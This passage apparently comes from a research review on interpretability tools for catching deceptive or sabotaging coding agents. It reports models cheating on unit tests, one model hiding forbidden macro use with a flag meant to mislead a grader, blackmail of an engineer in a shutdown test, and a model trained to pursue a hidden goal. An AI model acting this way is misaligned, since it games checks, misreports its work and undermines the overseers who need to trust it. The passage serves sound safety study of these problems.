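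Adding other models' agent records to the dictionary's training data might not be enough to capture the moments when a coding agent is misleading someone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that researchers normally train dictionaries on text that the model under study did not write. A model reading someone else's misleading report isn't misleading anyone itself, so its activations may lack the concept an investigator needs.

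### Sabotage or a mistake?

Suppose a company asks an agent to write an alarm that alerts an engineer when more than 5% of requests fail. The company's system stores the error rate as a fraction, so 5% is 0.05, but the agent writes:

```
if error_rate > 5:
    alert_engineer()
```

Suppose a coding agent sets an alarm to go off when the error rate exceeds 5, meaning 5%, but the program measures the rate as a fraction. The rate can't exceed 1, so the alarm never goes off. Confusing fractions with percentages is a common mistake, but it would also be a good way to disable an alarm on purpose. A feature that responds to bugs could be equally active in either case because the code is the same. A mistake calls for a correction and a better test, while sabotage would be a reason for the company to stop using the model and check everything else it wrote.

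An investigator would therefore want features that represent both the fault and the model's attitude to it. Useful features might represent that the threshold is wrong, that the user shouldn't find out, or that a grader will check the work. The table groups these as concealment features.

| | Concealment features inactive | Concealment features active |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code (`> 5`) | Probably a mistake, but possibly sabotage that the features missed | Possibly sabotage, or a mistake that the agent noticed and hid |
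| Sound code (`> 0.05`) | Ordinary work | A false alarm, or concealment of something else, such as a forbidden shortcut |

When an agent writes faulty code and concealment features are active, their timing could help to interpret the fault. If they become active before the agent writes the code, that suggests a plan. If they become active only in the closing message, the agent may have noticed its mistake and covered it up. If no concealment features are active, the fault may be a mistake, or the dictionary may have no such features, in which case every act of sabotage would look like a mistake.

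Even good features would mainly help an investigator decide what to read first. Suppose 10 of 10,000 faults are sabotage, and the concealment features are active in 80% of the sabotage and 2% of the mistakes. They would flag 8 cases of sabotage and about 200 mistakes, so about 4% of the flagged faults would be sabotage, compared with 0.1% of all faults. That would save a lot of reading, but 4% is far too low to conclude that a particular fault was deliberate.

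Detecting misuse requires different features, because an agent that helps a criminal break into a network may be doing exactly what the user asked, with nothing to hide from that user. An authorised security test can involve the same commands for a different purpose, so a feature for exploits would be active in both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates how hard the two are to separate. Without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe detected harmful requests in ordinary chat better than dictionary features did, and there is no obvious reason to expect the opposite for agents.

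### Models that learned to cheat

The published experiment closest to agent sabotage studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding examples that cheat on unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) by changing the tests, skipping them, or writing the expected answers into the code. They also studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, it tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

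Both cheating models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which asks 44 general questions, but they did worse than their honest counterparts on more specific tests. They were more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective such as efficiency. The cheating GPT-4o also made more false claims about events after its knowledge cutoff, but the cheating o3-mini did not.

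The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. This early warning came only from the feature's activity on the 44 general questions, so it couldn't identify the programs in which the model cheated.

To find features connected to the specific tests, Wang and colleagues then steered the original GPT-4o with the 100 features most active after the training on cheating. One was a deception feature, active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Raising it was the second most effective way to increase false answers about missing tools. A feature for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making the model remove safety checks. Raising either feature worsened the model's behaviour on all three tests, while raising the toxic persona feature worsened it on two but did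 not increase false answers about tools.

These features came from the same dictionary as before, which OpenAI trained on pre-training text. So a large dictionary can contain features relevant to cheating without being trained on agent records. But neither feature is specific to tests, graders or code, and a crime feature is presumably active on plenty of harmless fiction. The team calls the study preliminary and reports what happens when the features become more active in an honest model, but not whether making them less active stops a model from cheating.

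Wang and colleagues also found that a model's private reasoning can reveal the problem. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, a version of o3-mini without safety training referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. Anyone reading that reasoning could see this without a dictionary, so features are most useful when the model does not write down what it is doing.

### Discussing deception and acting on it

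Features for discussing a behaviour and features for carrying it out can look nearly the same in the examples that activate them most strongly. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner tried to distinguish them by looking at which later features each one influences. They weighted the connections by how often the features are active together, so rarely used connections counted for less.

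They tested this on 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, with random guessing averaging 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most activated each feature. The score improved to 0.381 when they added the later features, and to 0.355 when they also added the output words that each feature promotes. The groups were deliberately difficult, but it is still worrying that the usual way of labelling a feature did barely better than chance.

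They also applied the method to a blackmail test, in which an AI assistant learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. The team found several features related to desperation, but only one made the model blackmail the engineer when they raised it. That feature was connected to features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Someone building a monitor from the labels alone could easily have chosen one of the others.

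### What Anthropic found in its own models' records

Der, Kamath and Thompson write in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates* that Anthropic usually finds a worrying record first and then examines its features. They mention that Anthropic used contrastive prompts to narrow down the features for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which describes its tests of the model before release. In this method, researchers compare prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest and keep the features whose activity changes.

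Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one investigation from the Opus 4.6 audit in detail. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer, despite instructions to report results accurately.

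The model seems to have relied on its own earlier answer, though from the record alone its reply could look like a deliberate lie about what the tool returned. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the problem, which suggests that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output but had less influence on the reply.

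The features that explained this behaviour were about digits. A search limited to features for deception or bugs would probably have missed them, which is a reason to give investigators a broad dictionary. The published case includes an attribution estimate but no steering test of the two features. A natural check would be to raise the "ends in 92" feature and see whether the model then reports the tool's answer.

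A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like concealment. Anthropic told the model to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of instructions. The model used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of the script. Its written output contained no explanation, but a tool that translates activations into text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. In the table above, this case would count as concealment whether or not the script worked, because the model was hiding a broken rule rather than a fault. Because the finding came from the translation tool, it provides little evidence about whether a dictionary would have had the right feature.

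### One set of features per turn

Reading all the active features in an agent's record is impractical because the records are so long. With 100 active features per token, a record of 100,000 tokens has 10 million activations to interpret. Der and colleagues point out that many of these activations concern syntax or particular words and have nothing to do with safety.

Their proposed solution is to average the activations over a whole turn, meaning everything the user or the assistant writes before the other replies, and to train the dictionary on these averages:

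$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the turn. If the 100,000-token record has 200 turns, the same number of active features per turn would give only 20,000 activations.

They trained two dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M chats, one on averaged activations and one on single-token activations from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest single-token features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator would want to know.

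Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two sets of features. In a discrimination test, it had to use the features to pick out the right turn from a set of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% of the time with single-token features, which often give away specific phrases. In a test the team calls coverage, it judged which set described a turn more completely and preferred the averaged features 77% of the time. (Coverage in this sense is about describing one turn, not about how many of a model's concepts have a feature.)

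The improvement held on turns 150 times longer than the average in training, which is promising for agents. But the dictionary was trained on chats, and agent records differ from chats in more than length. Averaging also weakens brief signals. Suppose a concept has strength 20 on five tokens of a 2,000-token turn. It contributes 0.05 to the average, while a concept with strength 1 on every token contributes 1. Averaged features should therefore be better at detecting a persistent intention to deceive than at detecting one wrong threshold. An investigator could use them to find suspicious turns, then use single-token features to look for the faulty line.

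### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the tool behind the macro finding. It doesn't use a fixed list of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a short text $z$. A shortened copy, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - R(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(\mathbf{x}).$$

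As with a dictionary, this loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To make it readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The team compared the tool with a dictionary on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden goal. Anthropic had trained this model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

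The team trained both the translation tool and the dictionary on general text without the fictional documents. Auditors with the translation tool could succeed even without searching the model's training data. The dictionary did not reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward model bias itself. In an earlier version of the experiment, auditors succeeded with a dictionary trained on the fictional documents and failed with one trained without them.

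This is strong evidence that a dictionary's training data can determine whether it helps in an investigation. The model wasn't a coding agent, but the same problem seems likely with one. A dictionary trained on general text might have features for editing a test file and for a passing test, but none for cheating the grader. The comparison favours the translation tool in one respect, because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study.

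A newer alternative called the Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how changes there would affect what the model may say later. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a 2026 Russian-language news report, says Anthropic found that the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic" while a model forged a results file after being asked to improve a system's performance. It also reports that in a model Anthropic had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests.

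Those words can have innocent explanations, even though they seem well suited to investigating sabotage. According to The Insider, "fake" was also active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test, apparently because the model recognised that the situation was staged. If "fake" appears while an agent writes the broken alarm, it could mean that the alarm is fake or that the agent thinks the task is fake.

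In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work and towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives several reasons. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

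### What the newer tools miss

The translation tool has no fixed list of features, but it can still miss things. About 95% of its training text for the Claude models resembled pre-training data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models, so the text included few agent records. The tool did find the fictional study without being trained on it, which suggests that it can generalise beyond its training text, but this depended on the choice of layer. Output from a version for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

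It also invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specifics, and claims repeated over several tokens were more reliable. For example, a translation might correctly indicate that an agent is thinking about a grader but be wrong about what the grader will check. An accusation of sabotage would need separate evidence, which could come from an attribution graph, as it did for the misreported tool result.

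The tool can also miss evidence in long records, because translating every token generates too much text. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 100,000-token record would produce 50 million tokens. The team considers full translation impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of input. To check whether models knew they were being tested, the team sampled 50 tokens from each record. On the blackmail test, they found less awareness than the models had openly expressed, because the models had expressed it in only a small part of a long response.

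Sabotage could be even easier to miss. If 20 tokens of a 100,000-token record reveal a plan, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{20}{100{,}000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. A dictionary or a probe is cheap enough to run on every token, so it could direct the translation tool to the right part of the record, provided that it has a feature or direction for something in the plan.

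A model may also represent things it can't describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't describe its own trigger, even though other methods can detect the trigger. Dictionaries and probes may not have this problem because they don't rely on the model to describe its own activations.

Individual neurons need no separate training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their strongest passages, automatic descriptions and readings from the Jacobian lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Using neurons avoids the risk that a dictionary never learned a concept, but the neurons' descriptions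 still depend on which passages someone ran through the model. If those passages contained no agent records, a neuron that responds to hidden changes in test files could be mistaken for one that responds to ordinary file editing.

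## Does adding code to the training data fix the gaps?

Adding code to a dictionary's training data would probably give it more detailed code features, but how many of the gaps this would close is unknown. Researchers have found new features for other subjects, including chemistry and bioweapons, after adding text about them. Several people have trained dictionaries on code, but apparently none checked whether a matching dictionary trained on prose lacks the same security features.

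### Four ways to add a subject

Suppose a researcher has a general dictionary and wants better features for code. There are four main options:

- Mix extra code into the general text and train a new dictionary on the mixture, which is called oversampling.
- Train a new dictionary on code alone.
- Continue training the general dictionary on code, starting from its current weights.
- Freeze the general dictionary and train a small add-on dictionary on whatever it fails to reconstruct in code.

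Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, developed a version of the add-on. They run text on the new subject through the model and calculate the general dictionary's error on each activation, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. They then train the add-on to predict this error from the activation by minimising

$$\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}$$

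where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the add-on's output and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}$ is a sparsity penalty. The combined reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$. In the toy example from the first section, deleting the "SQL text" feature leaves an error of (0.2, 1, 0.2), which points mostly along the missing SQL direction. An add-on trained on many such errors should learn that direction.

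However, an add-on can learn only from the general dictionary's reconstruction error. If that dictionary already reconstructs SQL injection well from its features for SQL text and joining strings, it leaves little error from which the add-on could learn a feature for SQL injection itself. The method therefore seems better suited to concepts the dictionary lacks than to concepts it spreads over several features.

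### Oversampling bioweapons

In *Oversampling a Topic in the SAE Training Set*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) looked for features specific to bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found few, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. The most relevant features concerned supplies for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team then oversampled the topic by adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix. Afterwards, the feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts was active on text about modifying pathogens, and another important feature was active on text about dispersing viral particles.

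This is encouraging, but it comes from a short preliminary note that gives no figures for how much text the team added, how many features the dictionary gained or what it lost elsewhere. The note also doesn't report a test on text from an independent source, which would help rule out features that respond to the style of the synthetic examples.

Goodfire's work, like Anthropic's hidden-goal audit, suggests that the choice of training text matters. The company tried several combinations of datasets for a Llama 3 8B dictionary and found that LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the most effective features for chat applications.

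The frequency rule gives a rough idea of how much vulnerable code a dictionary would need. Suppose vulnerable programs make up a share $v$ of the training tokens, divided equally among $K$ kinds of vulnerability, and each program is $L$ tokens long. Each kind then appears once every $KL/v$ tokens. For a dictionary with $N$ live features, it will probably get its own feature if

$$v > \frac{KL}{N}.$$

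With 10 kinds, 200 tokens per program and 131,072 live features, $v$ must be at least 1.5%. With 100 kinds it must be at least 15%, which would leave much less room for other training data. The estimate counts each program as one appearance, so a feature that is active on several tokens per program might need a smaller $v$. Even if all the misaligned examples in the Llama and Qwen replication had been insecure code, their 0.5% share would have been enough for only about three kinds by this estimate.

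### Continued training and add-ons

In 2024, experimenters compared the other three methods on Google's first Gemma 2B model, using textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with only 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. Continued training and training on the textbooks alone each repaired slightly more of the damage the general dictionary did to the model's predictions than an add-on did.

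The add-on did better when judged by its features. Continued training barely changed the encoder, so the features still responded most strongly to the same passages. It seems to have made every feature slightly better at reconstructing the subject without creating any new ones. The add-on learned features that were rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to the old ones. Two people rated random features from the add-on and the textbook-only dictionary without knowing which was which, and judged the add-on's features more specific to the subject. Across mathematics and biology, they marked 22 of 200 features from the add-on as particularly nice, compared with 7 of 200 from the textbook-only dictionary.

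Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen2.5 7B with a billion tokens per subject. The table shows the percentage of variance each method explained on the new subject and on general web text.

| Method | Chemistry | General text | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary only | 57 | 72 | 46 | 72 |
| Continued training | 84 | 45 | 83 | 52 |
| New features, old ones frozen | 73 | 71 | 74 | 71 |
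| Add-on | 72 | 72 | 73 | 72 |

Continued training worked far better than the other methods on the new subject, but far worse on everything else. Its effects probably differed between the two experiments because they used different amounts of data. Training on a few million tokens hardly changed the general dictionary, while training on a billion overwrote much of it.

Adding new features directly to the dictionary and freezing the old ones worked almost as well as the add-on, although it used slightly more active features per token. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the old features rather than training on the error.

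The add-on had only 1,024 features, but some were clearly new. For example, one was active on text about chemical and thermal stability, while the most similar features in the general dictionary were about durability, legal protections and safety responsibilities. For code, the equivalent would be a feature for exploitable queries in a dictionary that previously had features only for databases and danger.

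### Finding enough text

An add-on trained on too little data can also do harm. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues found that add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Beyond about 200 million tokens, the loss was under 1%. The BigVul training set that Shan and colleagues used contains about 16,000 functions averaging around 470 tokens each, or roughly 8 million tokens. Half of the functions are safe. So a security add-on would probably need a lot of ordinary code as well.

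When data on a subject is scarce, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, take a small sample, retrieve similar documents from a large general collection, and continue training a general dictionary on them. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens into a training set of 13.9 million tokens. The resulting dictionary damaged Gemma 2B's predictions on physics text less than one they had trained further on the whole general collection.

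Retrieving training text by meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially when the dictionaries were tested on physics questions and instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar papers but made them worse on the instructions, probably because the dictionary had adapted to the format of the sample.

They also tested whether specialised dictionaries help with a practical problem. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The team removed the features most responsible for this. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession was then 76.0% with the general dictionaries and 88.5% with the specialised ones. After the team retrained the classifier on the same biased data, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised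 dictionaries added little at that point. The team also used balanced data to choose which features to remove, and someone with a real biased dataset might not have any.

Retrieval may work less well for vulnerabilities than for physics. A vulnerable function and its repaired version can differ by a single character, so a search for similar documents would return both, along with many harmless functions that do the same job. Starting from a collection of security fixes might help, since each fix contains both the vulnerable and the repaired code.

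Even in a specialised dataset, ordinary training favours common patterns because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the activations the dictionary handles worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss on activation $i$, $n$ is the number of activations in the batch, and $t$ controls how heavily high losses are weighted. If 99 activations have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.04, but the tilted loss with $t = 10$ is about 4.54, so training depends almost entirely on that one activation.

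Training with the tilt produced features for more of the rare words in physics papers, and a language model could describe the features more accurately. Without the tilt, the specialised features were no easier to describe than those from the general collection. The tilted features were also broader, which made them better for detecting rare concepts but gave less precise control. That might suit finding vulnerabilities, but because the worst cases dominate the loss, the dictionary could also learn features for corrupted files and other junk.

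### Training on whole conversations

How researchers divide the text can matter more than its subject. They often join documents and cut the result into equal-length blocks, so a conversation may follow part of an unrelated one. Because a model's activations depend on everything earlier in the block, they can reflect a combination of texts that would never occur in normal use.

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead ran each conversation through the model separately, using the model's own chat format. They trained dictionaries for seven Llama and Qwen models on about 41 million tokens each, then had GPT-4o rate features from 1 to 5 based on the five passages that most activated each one. The table shows the share of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct features that scored 4 or 5.

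| Training text | High-quality features |
|---|---|
| General text in blocks | 7.0% |
| Conversations in blocks | 10.2% |
| Whole conversations | 21.1% |

Switching from general text to conversations added 3.2 percentage points, and keeping the conversations whole added another 10.9. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, with both methods limited to 2,048 tokens, the method still reduced the damage to the model's predictions by about two thirds, so the improvement did not depend on longer inputs. However, there was little training data, and five passages are a weak basis for judging a feature.

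Chat data may also be less necessary than these results suggest. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 entirely on educational web pages, and still found features that could steer the models towards refusing requests. This doesn't show that the features represent refusal as precisely as features learned from chats would.

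For code, a complete file or agent session would be the equivalent of a whole conversation. Keeping these whole could matter a lot for vulnerabilities that depend on a distant line. But Li and colleagues cut their inputs off at 8,192 tokens, and 96.6% of their conversations were under 2,048. An agent session can be far longer, so someone would have to choose which parts to keep together.

### Dictionaries trained on code

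The table summarises what has happened with each method on code.

| Method | Tried on code? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Yes, with small amounts of insecure code | Found persona features, but did not test vulnerability features |
| Code alone | Yes, several times | Controlled regular expressions, reconstructed Python well and beat a probe on BigVul |
| Continued training | Yes, on sleeper agents | Found features for the trigger and for path traversal |
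| Add-on | Apparently not | Unknown |
| Whole agent sessions | Apparently not | Unknown |

The BigVul result comes from Shan and colleagues. Unlike ordinary dictionaries, theirs were trained on a single activation from each program, taken at its last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained 65,536 features on about 16,000 programs, roughly four features per example. A dictionary like this could easily learn features for individual programs. The team removed training functions that closely resembled test functions, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the test results. Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about what an ordinary dictionary would learn from billions of tokens of code.

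It also doesn't show that the features carry over to new languages. The team reports results for 13 languages, all of which are in the training data. Kotlin comes closest to a fair test because none of its five training files is vulnerable, but it has only one vulnerable file among its six test files. The team warns against reading much into results for languages with very small test sets.

The largest set of code dictionaries appears to be *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each dictionary has 40,960 features and was trained on 110 million tokens of coding text. The suite was built to select features for training a smaller model that drafts text for the main one, not to study security. But it includes a score for how specific each feature is to code, which could be a useful starting point for a search.

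Two smaller collections are closer to what security researchers need. *Sparse Autoencoders for Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, by rufimelo, contains dictionaries for three layers, trained on a dataset whose name suggests it consists of changes that fix security flaws. *sae-Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct-codeforces-8x*, by huypn16, contains dictionaries that were apparently trained on competitive programming data, for a model specialised in code. Comparing these with general dictionaries for the same models would be an easy first test of whether the added code helps.

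Agent data is even rarer. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy, but it used existing dictionaries. These revealed role-playing, switches between languages and degenerate output. A language model that summarised the records was better at finding strategic behaviour and bugs in the game environment. The dictionaries may have lacked features for strategy, or the summariser may have benefited from reading many turns together.

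### What added code can cost

More examples of a concept can lead a dictionary to split it into features that are too narrow. If it has separate SQL injection features for Python and PHP, a monitor that uses only the Python feature would miss the flaw in PHP. For attention layers, He and colleagues found that dictionaries with about 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less consistently than ones with about 16,000. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes, but don't test this. They varied the dictionary's size, but adding code to the training data could have a similar effect by giving code more of the available features.

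Adding code also reduces the share of other text in the training data. If code rises from 5% to 50% of the data, everything else falls from 95% to 50%. A concept that appears only in prose must then be 1.9 times as common within the prose to keep its feature, according to the frequency rule. Losing prose features could be a serious problem for someone studying sabotage, because the persona features linked to misalignment are active on villains, sarcasm and fiction. The dictionary might represent vulnerabilities very well but no longer be able to represent the kind of character that would insert one on purpose.

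The Qwen3.8 dictionaries suggest that training on more code may make a dictionary worse at reconstructing a model's reasoning, which an investigator might well care about more than its code. Versions trained on 50 million coding tokens lost 8.5% on a measure of how well they reconstruct the model's "thinking" text, and the final versions, trained on 110 million, lost 16%.

Added text can also produce features that the model doesn't use, like the look-alike backdoor features in Anthropic's control experiment. Synthetic data makes the problem worse if its examples share stock phrases. If every vulnerable program contains a comment beginning "Note that this code", the dictionary may learn a feature for the comment instead of the vulnerability.

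### Checking what a new feature represents

To help distinguish a genuine vulnerability feature from these other possibilities, a researcher can test it on programming languages absent from the dictionary's training data, steer the model with it, and repeat the training on a control model.

| What the feature represents | Active in new languages? | Does steering change security? | Appears in a random control? |
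|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability the model represents and uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| A vulnerability the model represents but doesn't use when writing | Yes | Little or no effect | No |
| The vulnerability in one language | No | Possibly, in that language | No |
| Wording of the added text | No, if the new programs are worded differently | No | Often |

New languages are a good test only if the programs also come from a new source. If one language model wrote all the examples, the same coding patterns might appear in both the Python and the Ruby programs. The test should also include the repaired version of each program, to distinguish a feature for vulnerabilities from a feature for database code, which would also be active on vulnerable queries in every language.

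Steering a model strongly in almost any direction can make it write worse code, so the researcher should also compare the new feature with random directions of the same length, and measure ordinary bugs separately from security holes.

The simplest control is a copy of the model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from such a copy can get automatic scores similar to those of features from the trained model. A convincing label such as "SQL injection" is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept. If the random copy yields an equally good detector, the text alone is enough to explain it. For a feature that supposedly belongs to a backdoor, a better control is the same model before the backdoor was added.

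### An experiment on the share of code

A direct test of whether adding code closes the gaps would keep the model and the dictionary size fixed and vary only the training text. For example, researchers could train dictionaries with 131,072 features on one middle layer of an open 7-billion-parameter coding model, using 2 billion tokens for each dictionary. Code would make up 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of those tokens, in place of prose. With five random seeds for each share, this would require 30 dictionaries.

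The mixture with 0% code would need careful filtering, since web pages and chats contain a lot of code. It should keep ordinary discussions of security, to show how much a dictionary can learn about vulnerabilities from prose alone.

The researchers would allow Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP in the training text but remove all Go, Ruby and C#. They would choose ten kinds of vulnerability that occur in all seven languages, such as SQL injection and path traversal. For each kind, they would train a linear probe on the four included languages and test it on the other three. If the probe failed, they would drop that kind from the comparison, because the model might not have a concept of it that is shared across languages.

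Even with 50% code, many kinds of vulnerability would probably be too rare to get their own features under the frequency rule. The researchers should therefore repeat the mixtures that contain at least 5% code, with vulnerable programs making up 2% of the total text and their repaired versions another 2%. With ten kinds of vulnerability and 200 tokens per program, 2% is just above the 1.5% threshold calculated earlier. The repeats would add 20 dictionaries and separate the effect of more code from that of more vulnerabilities.

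To score a dictionary, the researchers would pick the best feature for each vulnerability using only the four included languages, then measure its AUROC on vulnerable and repaired programs in the other three. They could compare it with the probe as follows:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{feature}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{probe}} - 0.5}$$

If the feature's AUROC is 0.70 and the probe's is 0.90, $R$ is 0.5, meaning the feature has half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Choosing the feature before the test is essential because, even if all 131,072 features were independent noise, the best of them would have an AUROC of about 0.76 by chance on 50 vulnerable and 50 repaired programs.

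The researchers should also score small groups of features, in case several features together represent one vulnerability, and check how well each dictionary represents personas and other concepts from prose. For the most promising features, they should run the steering tests and train matching dictionaries on a copy of the model with random weights.

If $R$ rose steadily with the share of ordinary code, a lack of code would be a good explanation for the missing features. If $R$ rose only after the researchers added vulnerable programs, ordinary code would not be enough, and each new kind of fault might need its own examples. If $R$ improved only for the four included languages, that would mean the features were tied to those languages. If $R$ stayed low in every mixture while the probe did well, the more likely causes would be the dictionary's size or the training method.
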